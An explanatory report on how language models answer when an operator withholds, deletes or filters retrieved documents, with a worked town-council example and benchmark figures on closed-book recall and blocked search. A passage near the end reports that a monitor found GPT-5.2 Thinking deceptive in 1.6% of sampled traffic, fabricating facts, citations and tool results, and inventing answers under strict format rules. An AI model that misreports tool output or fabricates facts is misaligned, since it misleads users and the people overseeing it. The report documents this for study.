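# How language models behave when retrieval is withheld, filtered or restricted

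## What does it mean to restrict a language model's retrieval?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. Many chatbots, office assistants and research tools work this way, because a model's training stops at some date and rarely covers an organisation's private files. RAG also seems to let the operator, the company or institution that runs the system, control what the system can say by choosing the documents. Restricting retrieval means limiting which documents reach the model, for instance by turning search off, removing documents or filtering the results.

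None of these measures changes what the model learned in training, so whether one works on a given question depends on that knowledge and on what the remaining documents contain.

### Facts in the weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. During pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve its predictions. Good predictions about Hungary require something that works like a record of its capital, though nobody enters such facts one at a time. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the example "The capital of Hungary is", which a model will probably continue with "Budapest". A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without any document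 in its input. Answering with no retrieval and no documents is called closed-book answering, as in an exam without notes.

Language models learn facts largely through repetition in their pretraining text. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted fictional facts in that text and tracked the probability that the model gave them. Knowledge built up through many small "micro-updates" and decayed unless the fact appeared again. How often a fact occurs in the pretraining text strongly predicts recall, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), and models learn many of the common facts early. Frequency does not fully determine recall, though. *LMEnt* (2025) found a model still learning and forgetting facts as pretraining went on, and when a fact first appeared may also matter.

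Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of published works to subjects with fewer than fifty, and checked the references against bibliographic databases. Across a core group of 16 models, recall quality followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

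where P is the number of parameters, S the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ fitted constants. P and S together explained 60% of the variance. Their proposed explanation is that a common topic leaves a stronger signal in the weights, while a larger model suffers less interference between the many facts that share them. Since S counts works on a topic and not appearances of a particular fact, the formula is a poor guide to any single question. It does suggest where withholding documents will achieve least, namely with a large model and a well-covered subject.

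A model can also store a fact in only one direction. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A". A model relying on its weights can only guess about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

### From question to answer

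Before it takes any questions, a RAG system splits its documents into passages and builds an index over them, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. The documents and the index together form the datastore. When a question comes in, the system turns it into a query, sometimes after rewriting it, and searches the index. Keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the query. Dense search converts the query and passages into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match, so it can find a passage that makes the same point in other words. Many systems run both. Another model may then reorder the results, and the system puts the best few in the language model's input with the question. The language model writes its answer from that combined text.

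A simple pipeline goes through these steps once. In a search agent, the model itself issues the queries, reads the results and can search again. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) let agents search an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages up to eight times per question. For most agents, each search returned the top five passages.

A standard search tool returns the highest-scoring passages available, even when none of them contains the answer, and its output doesn't indicate that the search failed. Deleting a document therefore doesn't reduce the number of passages the model receives, because the next passage in the ranking takes its place.

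A model's datastore often overlaps with its training data. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them datastores of either new text or text from their own pretraining. For models of 728 million parameters or more, the pretraining text gave 72–92% of the improvement that new text gave, measured by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. So a model may be unable to recall a document it was trained on, and retrieving that document still helps. Commercial models are much larger, and the share may differ for them.

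### Where an operator can intervene

Suppose the invented town of Eastmere has an assistant that searches its records, and a resident asks which firm built the waterworks. A 2019 contract notice names Dunmarrow as the builder, and a 2023 newspaper article repeats this. Council minutes record that the builder of the waterworks also built the town swimming pool, and a maintenance log names Dunmarrow as the builder of the pool. The council is now in a legal dispute with Dunmarrow and wants the assistant to stop naming the firm. With full retrieval, the notice comes up first and the assistant answers "Dunmarrow".

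The simplest restriction is to turn search off, so that the model answers closed-book. If the waterworks drew wide press coverage before the knowledge cutoff, the model may still answer "Dunmarrow". For a small town, it will more likely name a plausible but wrong firm or abstain (reply that the answer is unknown).

The council could instead delete documents from the datastore. If it deletes the notice, the article moves up the ranking and the answer stays the same. If it deletes the article too, the minutes and the maintenance log together still give the name, provided the search finds both. A search agent is more likely to find both than a single-pass pipeline, because it can look up the waterworks, learn about the pool, and then look up the pool. If the search returns only irrelevant passages, such as one about a road contract, the model may name the road builder. Deletion also has to cover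 anything the system generated from a deleted file. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) points out that removing a file and its index entry leaves information behind in any summary built from it.

A filter leaves the datastore unchanged and screens the results of each query by site, date or user permission. Commercial search tools let users filter by site with lists of allowed or blocked domains. In Eastmere, a filter that allows only the council's own site keeps the notice and drops the newspaper article, while a filter for documents since 2020 keeps the article and drops the notice. The assistant answers "Dunmarrow" in both cases. Under a permission filter, a procurement officer might get the notice while a resident does not, so they receive different answers to the same question. All of these filters depend on correct labels. If a clerk once attached the notice to a public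 meeting agenda, the copy carries the agenda's permissions, and a resident could retrieve it.

The search tool can also return a refusal, a short message in place of passages. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several forms, from an empty list to a sentence explaining that the index may lack the information. A model that receives a refusal may abstain, rephrase the query and search again, or answer "Dunmarrow" from its weights. The tool needs a rule for when to refuse, and a rule that blocks questions about the waterworks probably won't block a question about the pool.

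Finally, the council can instruct the model to use only the documents it receives and to answer "unknown" when they don't contain the answer. The instruction removes no information, so if the notice is still in the datastore, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will answer "Dunmarrow" and cite the notice. The instruction is useful alongside deletion or filtering because it is meant to stop the model from answering from its parametric knowledge, which those measures don't affect. It works only to the extent that the model complies.

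### How a restricted answer survives

In these cases, the model recovers the withheld name from its weights, from other documents that contain the same information, or by inference from what remains.

Models differ widely in how much they can recall from their weights. Chandradevan and colleagues deleted the answer passages for 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still answered 4.3% of the questions correctly with the ordinary search tool, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered 41.6% correctly with the same passages missing.

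Duplicates are hard to remove. To make a question unanswerable, the same experiment had to remove about 30 passages from the source articles, plus any other passage that contained the answer as a string of text. Searching for the answer string matters because another entry can give the same answer under a different description, which a search for copies of the deleted record would miss. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deliberately built test databases with such entries. For example, after the record of the capital of the United States is deleted, another record still lists Washington, D.C. as the "Seat of Government" of the "Government of United States".

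Inference needs no document that states the answer at all. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, a test of whether assistants with long-term memory can forget on request, give the example of a contract that names a firm, a filing that names the firm's owner, and dinner records that name the owner's spouse. Other secrets in the test come out by joining several records about one person, by combining figures, or by putting events in order. Zhang and colleagues state exactly what a deletion must achieve. Let D be the messages that state the secret, and let each S be a smallest set of other messages that together imply it. A deletion X forgets the secret when

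D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

In words, X must include every outright statement of the secret and at least one member of every combination that gives it away. For Eastmere, this means deleting the notice, the article, and either the minutes or the maintenance log. Zhang and colleagues' secrets are harder to hide because each has about sixteen such combinations on average, and breaking them all takes at least three deletions on average. In their checks, no single piece of evidence gave a secret away, while the combined evidence did so 96–99% of the time. They designed the secrets to be derivable, so these figures show that combined evidence can reveal a secret, but not how often this happens in ordinary archives.

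### Measuring the effect

To find out whether an answer came from retrieved text or from the model's own parameters, researchers ask the same model the same questions with full retrieval, with restricted retrieval, and with no retrieval (closed-book). Raeesi and Roed do this in their audit of limited memory language models, which developers pre-train to look facts up in an external database instead of memorizing them. They ask about each fact with the database intact, then with the fact deleted and retrieval still on, then with the fact deleted and retrieval off, and they log the entries that each search returns. From these results they derive a formal breakdown, by source, of the answers that survive deletion.

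Each answer counts as correct, wrong or abstained. Wrong answers and abstentions should be reported separately because a confident wrong answer misleads the person who asked, though an operator who only wants to keep a name out might accept either. The sorting is rough. Chandradevan and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains a reference answer, and recognise abstentions from a fixed list of phrases. They checked the results with a language model, which confirmed the abstentions but showed that the matching had marked some correct answers as wrong.

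For a single question, the three runs combine as follows.

| Full retrieval | Restricted retrieval | Closed-book | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Wrong or abstained | The remaining documents supply the answer, directly or by inference |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | The weights hold the answer; the documents may supply it as well |
| Correct | Wrong or abstained | Wrong or abstained | The restriction removed the answer, at least for this wording |
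| Correct | Wrong or abstained | Correct | The weights hold the answer, but it did not come out under the restriction |
| Wrong or abstained | Any | Any | The question is a poor test of the restriction |

Without the closed-book column, the top two rows look identical, and so do the next two. If the assistant still answers "Dunmarrow" after the council deletes the notice and the article, staff may keep searching the archive for a third document when the name is coming from the model's weights. If the name disappears, staff may assume the deletion worked, although the model can still produce the name and may give it to a resident who words the question differently.

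*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, with every tool removed. Even a perfect filter would appear to leak on those questions, because the model can answer them without retrieval. One remedy is to use questions whose answers the model could not have learned in training. LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and every model tested scored below 2% on them without tools.

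Fouilhé and colleagues encountered the opposite error. They put false statements in the input, such as a wrong capital for a country, and recorded whether the model repeated the false statement or gave the answer from its weights. On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the stored answer, which could be mistaken for faithful use of the supplied text. But without the false statements, several of these models could not name a single author correctly, so they had no stored answer to override. Similarly, a restriction tested only on a small model can look effective because the model lacks the knowledge, then fail when the operator moves to a larger one.

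Citations do not show that an answer came from retrieval either. Tang and colleagues note that a model may attach a source to an answer it already had. They would credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model could not answer without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer.

The closed-book run can also miss facts that are in the weights, because a model may fail one question about a fact and still have it stored. Wording affects the other runs as well. Raeesi and Roed put their questions in six forms. With the full database, the average word-overlap score ranged from about 17% for prompts that opened with worked examples to about 57% for sentences that the model had to continue. After deletion, all six forms scored between 7% and 10%. The measured loss from the same deletion therefore ranged from 10 to 48 points, depending on how the question was phrased.

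A failure in the restricted run can mislead too, because the search may have missed evidence that another query would find. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a test that skips the search and gives the model every surviving record connected with the secret. In Eastmere, that would mean putting both the minutes and the maintenance log in the input and asking again who built the waterworks.

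## How much can a model answer with retrieval switched off?

With search off and no documents in its input, a large language model still answers many factual questions from its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5, without web access, answered 55% of a set of deliberately hard questions correctly and 40% wrongly. The proportions of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions depend on the model, the question and the wording of the prompt.

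### Closed-book scores on hard questions

The 55% comes from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with short answers. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about a later version of the test, the creators chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. A model will probably do better on everyday questions. The table gives OpenAI's results for seven models without web access. The "thinking" models, o3 and o4-mini, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. "Mini" and "nano" mark smaller models.

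| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

The last two columns are calculations from OpenAI's figures. They assume that a model abstained whenever its answer was neither right nor wrong.

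o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini recalled almost the same share of the answers, but o4-mini got three quarters of the questions wrong, compared with about a quarter for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If an operator withheld the documents from both, o4-mini would give users far more false information.

These proportions also change when a developer updates a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October version. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44%, and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. The change is small, but the operator of a restricted system didn't choose it and may not have noticed.

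Google later built SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. Google's score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of all questions that the model gets right and P is the share it gets right among those it attempts. The score rewards a model for declining when it would otherwise be wrong. Applied to the figures above, the formula gives gpt-5-thinking-mini about 0.30 and o4-mini about 0.24, although o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, reports R alone, which reverses the order.

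Epoch AI found that models varied widely in their willingness to answer. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI started adding a short instruction after each question, telling the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and asking for its single best guess. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired its earlier scores, and results from before and after the change are not comparable.

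A single sentence added to the prompt can make a model that declines most closed-book questions answer nearly all of them. An operator who treats abstention as a safeguard may therefore underestimate what the model can reveal. Many of the extra answers will be wrong, but some will contain facts the operator wanted to withhold.

Another test, AA-Omniscience, measures what models do with questions they can't answer. It puts 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering to models without web search. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* defines the test's hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partly wrong answers and abstentions. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 75%. GPT-5.5 scored 85.53%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 49.87% and Claude Opus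 4.7 36.18%. When GPT-5.5 lacked the answer, it usually gave a false one, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly a third of such cases.

Published hallucination rates are easy to misread because the term has no fixed meaning. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, it's the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, which is 40% for gpt-5-thinking. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, and by that definition the same results would give 89%. In tests of longer answers, the term usually means the share of claims that are false.

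### Error rates with browsing on and off

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with and without browsing because ChatGPT can browse the web by default, while many requests from other companies' software come without browsing. It used two public sets of prompts. LongFact asks for detailed responses about broad concepts or specific things such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable individuals. One run of o3 listed the factual claims in each response, and a second run, with web access, marked each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI charted the share of false claims in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

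| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, off | gpt-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts (LongFact) | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Specific things (LongFact) | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Turning browsing off raised the error rate in every row. The increase was modest for broad concepts and roughly fourfold for biographies in both models. A likely reason is that thousands of documents explain a well-known concept, while the dates and jobs in one person's career may appear in only a few.

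A newer model doesn't necessarily recall facts more accurately in every area. Offline, the older GPT-4o, which doesn't write out reasoning first, had lower error rates than gpt-5-thinking on both LongFact sets (0.9% and 1.1%) but a higher one on biographies (5.6%).

Without web access, the same gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, but only 1% to 4% of its claims in the long responses here were wrong. In a long response, the model can choose to mention only facts it knows well. SimpleQA asks for one particular fact, so the model has no such choice. An operator trying to withhold a particular fact is in a situation closer to SimpleQA, because the user chooses the fact, as when a resident asks who built the waterworks.

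The grading adds some uncertainty, because the grader, o3, made errors in about 5% of its own claims even with browsing on. OpenAI also tested ordinary ChatGPT conversations, only with browsing enabled, using another automatic grader that agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives false-claim rates of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3 in that test, each higher than that model's rate on the public prompts with browsing.

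Later figures for OpenAI's models are harder to compare. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's reporting, gives average rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and adds that browsing lowers the GPT-5.2 figure. The GPT-5 rate is several times the 4.5% that OpenAI published for GPT-5 with browsing in August 2025. The gap may not be due to browsing alone, because the prompts and grading may also have differed.

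VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports OpenAI's internal results for GPT-5.3 Instant, a faster model from March 2026, on medicine, finance, law and similar subjects. Compared with an earlier model, it hallucinated 26.8% less with web access and 19.7% less when relying on its internal knowledge. These figures don't show how much its hallucination rate differs between the two conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. The card gives no separate result for browsing off.

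Even with browsing on, a model's weights contribute to its answers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* reports that the model is better at balancing what it finds online with its own knowledge, for example by using what it already knows to put recent news in context. An operator who limits such a model to approved sites restricts what it can retrieve, but not what it can draw from its weights.

Tests built for search agents usually show a much larger gap between performance with and without retrieval, partly because of how developers choose the questions. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a system for training search agents that writes questions from linked facts. The system gives each question to a language model without tools and discards it if the model answers correctly. It also rewrites some questions so that a model is unlikely to answer them from memory alone, for instance by replacing the name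 of a city with "the city about two hours' drive west of" another place, which calls for a map tool.

When developers filter out the questions a model can answer without tools, the ones left are those it failed. If they compare scores with and without search on these questions, the gap reflects how they chose the questions as well as the value of search. LiveBrowseComp has a similar effect because it asks about recent facts. In an ordinary assistant, where many people ask about well-known things, turning search off will lower accuracy much less.

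### What decides whether a fact is in the weights

As the first section described, recall improves with the size of the model and with how often a fact appears in the training text. SimpleQA accuracy fits this pattern, falling from 55% for the full GPT-5 reasoning model to 22% for mini and 11% for nano, although the models may differ in more than size.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained T5 to answer questions without documents, known as closed-book answering. Accuracy rose with model size and could compete with systems that searched for the answer. In 2021, DeepMind built RETRO, a language model that consulted a large text database during training. With the database disconnected, RETRO predicted text nearly as well as an ordinary model of similar size, so training with a database had not stopped it from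 storing general knowledge in its weights. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, while retrieval helped most with obscure ones. Since then, models have grown far larger, test designers have moved to questions that earlier models failed, and some models have started to decline a large share of questions, so closed-book accuracy on an old test is weak evidence of how a current model will perform.

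Singh and colleagues, whose small models appear in the first section, also measured how the value of retrieval changes with the scale of training. They trained models of six sizes on up to 100 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). They tested each model with no datastore and with datastores of increasing size, up to 20 billion tokens. With retrieval on, each question came with the top five passages from the same search system. The nine question sets, which included SimpleQA and Natural Questions, covered reasoning, science and general knowledge.

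Their main measure was the model's error in predicting the correct answer, calculated from the probability it gave that answer. They fitted the error with this formula:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^−δ · ((D/N)/10)^−ζ · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. P(N, D) is the error with retrieval off, which falls as either N or D grows. The rest of the formula is the improvement from retrieval. C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted separately for each question set. A larger model gains less from retrieval when δ is positive, and a model with more training text per parameter gains less when ζ is positive.

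Both constants were positive on seven of the nine question sets. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which test reasoning more than recall. For SimpleQA, δ was 0.81, so a model ten times larger, with the same amount of training text per parameter, would gain only about 15% as much from the same datastore. For Natural Questions, δ was 0.60, so the larger model would gain about 25% as much.

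On the multiple-choice sets, retrieval raised accuracy more for larger and more heavily trained models. When a small model gives the right answer almost no probability, a retrieved passage may multiply that probability many times and still leave a wrong option ahead. In a larger model the right answer may already be a close second, so a smaller increase can change the choice. Withholding retrieval can therefore reduce a large model's accuracy more than a small model's, even though the large model's probabilities shift less.

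The size of the datastore mattered surprisingly little. Singh and colleagues got a median of 91% of the largest improvement they observed from a datastore with one token per model parameter, and datastores up to twenty times that size added only the rest. Their smaller datastores were random subsets of the larger ones, so deleting most of a large, general collection at random might barely change average performance. Some individual facts could still become unavailable, and an operator who watches only the average score could miss that loss.

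The formula had an average error of 6.3% when predicting results for combinations of model and training left out of the fit. When Singh and colleagues left out an entire model size, the error rose to 11%, and on SimpleQA it was 19%. The formula is therefore a weak basis for extrapolating to much larger commercial models. Singh and colleagues also used only one simple search system, and better-worded queries improved retrieval on knowledge-heavy questions.

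### Why a closed-book score understates what the weights hold

Singh and colleagues found that models benefit from retrieving their own training text, which suggests that weights can contain more than a model states unaided. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. Part of the gap comes from grading. If the answer key for the material of the Washington Square Arch lists "Tuckahoe marble", a strict comparison rejects "marble". Questions with several correct answers, such as the teams a footballer has played for, cause similar problems.

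Retrieval-constrained decoding limits what the model can write. For each question, a program collects candidate answers from a knowledge base, such as every material it lists for any structure, and stores the names as a tree of possible beginnings and continuations. As the model writes its answer, the program permits only tokens that continue one of the names, plus a separator that lets the model give more than one answer. The weights stay the same and the model receives no document about the subject, so it has to choose among the names using what it learned in training.

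El Hamdani and colleagues tested this on 19,137 general-knowledge questions. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gives. They also ran a version in which the model could write any of 3.6 million names, to measure how much the short list of candidates helped.

| Model | Free answer | Any of 3.6 million names | Short list of candidates |
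|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (70 billion parameters) | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |

The larger model kept only 3.5 points of its 13.7-point gain when it could choose from the full set of names. The rest came from the short list, which works rather like the options in a multiple-choice exam. The smaller model kept 8.3 points of its 12.2-point gain, so more of its apparent ignorance was probably due to the form of its answers. Lucky guessing doesn't explain the scores, because always giving the most common answer for each type of question scored only 5.1%.

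The short list helped even more on a second set of questions about specialised subjects, raising the larger model's score from 8.7% to 32.0%. On questions about a singer's voice type, its score rose from 0% to 45.3%. There are few voice types, so listing them makes the questions much easier.

Putting the candidates in the prompt can also work. On questions whose candidate lists fitted in the input, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 32.5% with the list in its prompt and 33.0% under constrained decoding. For some of the smaller models, including the list lowered the score.

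The assistant in Eastmere may therefore abstain when a resident asks who built the waterworks, but still pick "Dunmarrow" when the resident names four local builders and asks which one it was. An operator who wants to know what the model could reveal should ask the question both ways. A model guessing at random would pick the right name a quarter of the time, so one correct answer proves little. The operator needs to repeat the test with the names in a different order and with other firms on the list.

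### When a fluent answer is an invention

A language model produces a remembered fact and an invented one by the same process, predicting likely text from what came before, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether the weights hold the fact. For example, the citation pattern of surnames, year, title and journal appears constantly in training data, but any particular reference may appear only a few times. The model can then fill in the pattern with details that sound right for the topic.

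Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, which reprints part of a Nature article, reports results from the researcher Akari Asai. Without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o. If "half" is exact, GPT-4o got nearly four in five wrong. The 39% includes both citations of papers that don't exist and flawed citations of real papers, which a reader may still be able to find.

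The risk varies by subject. In the tests of scholarly references described in the first section, Smith and colleagues found that reference quality fell for smaller models and for topics with fewer published works. When an operator removes a specialised archive and leaves the model to answer from memory, the archive's subject is probably the one on which the model's references are least reliable.

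Models also invent material in ordinary use. OpenAI used an automatic monitor that read GPT-5.2 Thinking's chain of reasoning, and estimated that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of sampled production traffic. Deception here includes fabricated facts and citations, and false statements about what a tool returned. OpenAI measured more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but suspects that some were false alarms caused by its process for removing personal details from conversations.

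Strict format requirements in a prompt can make a model more likely to make up an answer. When OpenAI removed the images that test questions referred to, GPT-5.2 Thinking at first seemed more willing than earlier models to make up answers. Some of the prompts had requirements such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed them when it should have reported that the image was missing. The same could happen in an assistant with no search if its operator requires every reply to be a name or a date, so the required format should allow "unknown" as an answer.

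## What happens when search works but the supporting documents are blocked?

Evidence blocking is the extreme case of filtering search results. The model can still search and read other documents, but the operator removes every document that supports the correct answer. In a 2026 test, six large models all did much worse under evidence blocking than with no search at all, even though their weights were the same in both conditions.

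### Blocked search compared with no search

The test is part of the pilot study in *LiveBrowseComp*, whose benchmark of recent facts appears in the first section. The study examined whether search agents discover answers on the web or mostly use it to check answers they already have. First, six models attempted four existing benchmarks without any tools. Each model had four tries at each question, and its score on a benchmark was the share of questions it got right at least once. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 pairings of model and benchmark.

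MiniMax M2.5's 44.5% on BrowseComp comes from this test, which allows four tries and so favours a model that guesses. If only one of the four tries was right on each question it passed, its accuracy on a single try would be about 11%.

For the blocked condition, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. The library's creators sorted the documents for each question into four groups. Evidence documents contain direct evidence for the answer, gold documents are other high-quality supporting material, hard negatives look relevant but don't help, and the rest are irrelevant. The researchers built the search index from only the hard negatives and irrelevant documents. The agents could search as usual but had no access to the live web.

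| Model | No search | Blocked search | Share of no-search score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 69% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 65% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 60% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 76% |

On average, blocked search cost the models about three quarters of the questions they could answer with no search.

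The researchers used the library's labels to decide what to remove, and they don't report searching the remaining documents for the answer, as Chandradevan and colleagues did in the experiment in the first section. Some supporting text may therefore have stayed in the index, but that would have raised the blocked scores, so it can't explain the fall. A bigger limitation is that the table reports only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the agents answered wrongly or abstained when they stopped giving the right answer.

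### Were the agents only checking what they already believed?

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the fall to what it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. On this account, an agent forms a guess from its weights and then searches for support. If the support is there, the agent answers correctly and appears to have found the answer by searching, but otherwise it has no good way to continue.

Part of the researchers' evidence comes from the agents' search records on BrowseComp-Plus, where they traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries contained information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third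 of the time.

Results on the new benchmark also fit this explanation. Its questions depend on facts too recent for the models to have learned. Human searchers solved 31% of them, compared with 30% of BrowseComp's, but all 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. MiniMax M2.5, which had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, came last on the new benchmark with 28.0%. On BrowseComp, agents answered a cluster of questions after very few searches, as they would if they only needed to confirm a guess. That cluster largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

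This is good evidence that memory raises scores on older benchmarks, but weaker evidence about why blocked search did worse than no search. When the supporting documents were blocked, the agents gave up most of the answers they had given without search, even though their own guesses had shaped their searches. If they had mostly ignored what they retrieved and trusted those guesses, useless documents should have done little harm.

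Differences in the prompts may account for part of the fall. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain and to commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues. The default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and to "avoid unsupported speculation". The search prompt therefore discouraged an agent from giving a right answer that it remembered but couldn't support, while the closed-book prompt told it to give that answer. In Epoch AI's tests, described in the previous section, adding one sentence that asked for a best guess almost eliminated refusals to answer. Wording probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the two Kimi models used a different search prompt and lost a larger share of their answers than the other four.

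An agent may also be reasoning sensibly from a false assumption. Suppose it thinks its guess has a 40% chance of being right. It expects a search to find support 80% of the time if the guess is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) When the search finds nothing, the chance that the guess is right becomes

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

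When the operator has removed the supporting documents, a search that finds no support is not evidence against the agent's guess, which still has a 40% chance of being right. The agent would be right to lose confidence if the index were complete, but it can't tell whether documents are missing.

The hard negatives probably also caused some of the damage. They resemble the missing evidence, so they can lead an agent to a wrong candidate that fits several of the clues. In a long search, an agent may also lose track of an early guess after reading many pages of text.

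A cleaner experiment would use the same instructions with and without search, and check whether the correct answer appeared in the agent's reasoning before the agent dropped it. Without these controls, the blocked-search result shows that agents lose remembered answers when the evidence is missing, but not how much of the loss comes from the habit of searching for confirmation.

### When every document is false or irrelevant

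In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) controlled the documents more tightly by generating them. Each time an agent searched, another language model wrote a single document in reply. The researchers could make that document reliable, false, irrelevant to the question, or apparently untrustworthy. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which take a few steps through Wikipedia to answer, and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. Each agent could search up to 100 times per question.

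When every document was relevant but false, the systems still answered about 34% of the HotpotQA questions correctly on average. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, answered 60% correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average was 0.3%.

To find out where the HotpotQA answers came from, Rousseau and colleagues ran a no-search baseline, in which each system received only the question. Scores ranged from 19% to 69% on HotpotQA and from 0% to 2% on BrowseComp-Plus. Because the systems could already answer many HotpotQA questions without reading anything, the correct answers they gave when shown false documents may not show skill at spotting errors. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that nobody should use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without such a baseline.

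Some of this apparent knowledge may be lucky guessing. HotpotQA's comparison questions often name two things and ask which to choose. Without search, GPT-5 nano at medium effort got 91% of the comparison questions right, but only 46% of the "bridge" questions, in which one fact leads to the next.

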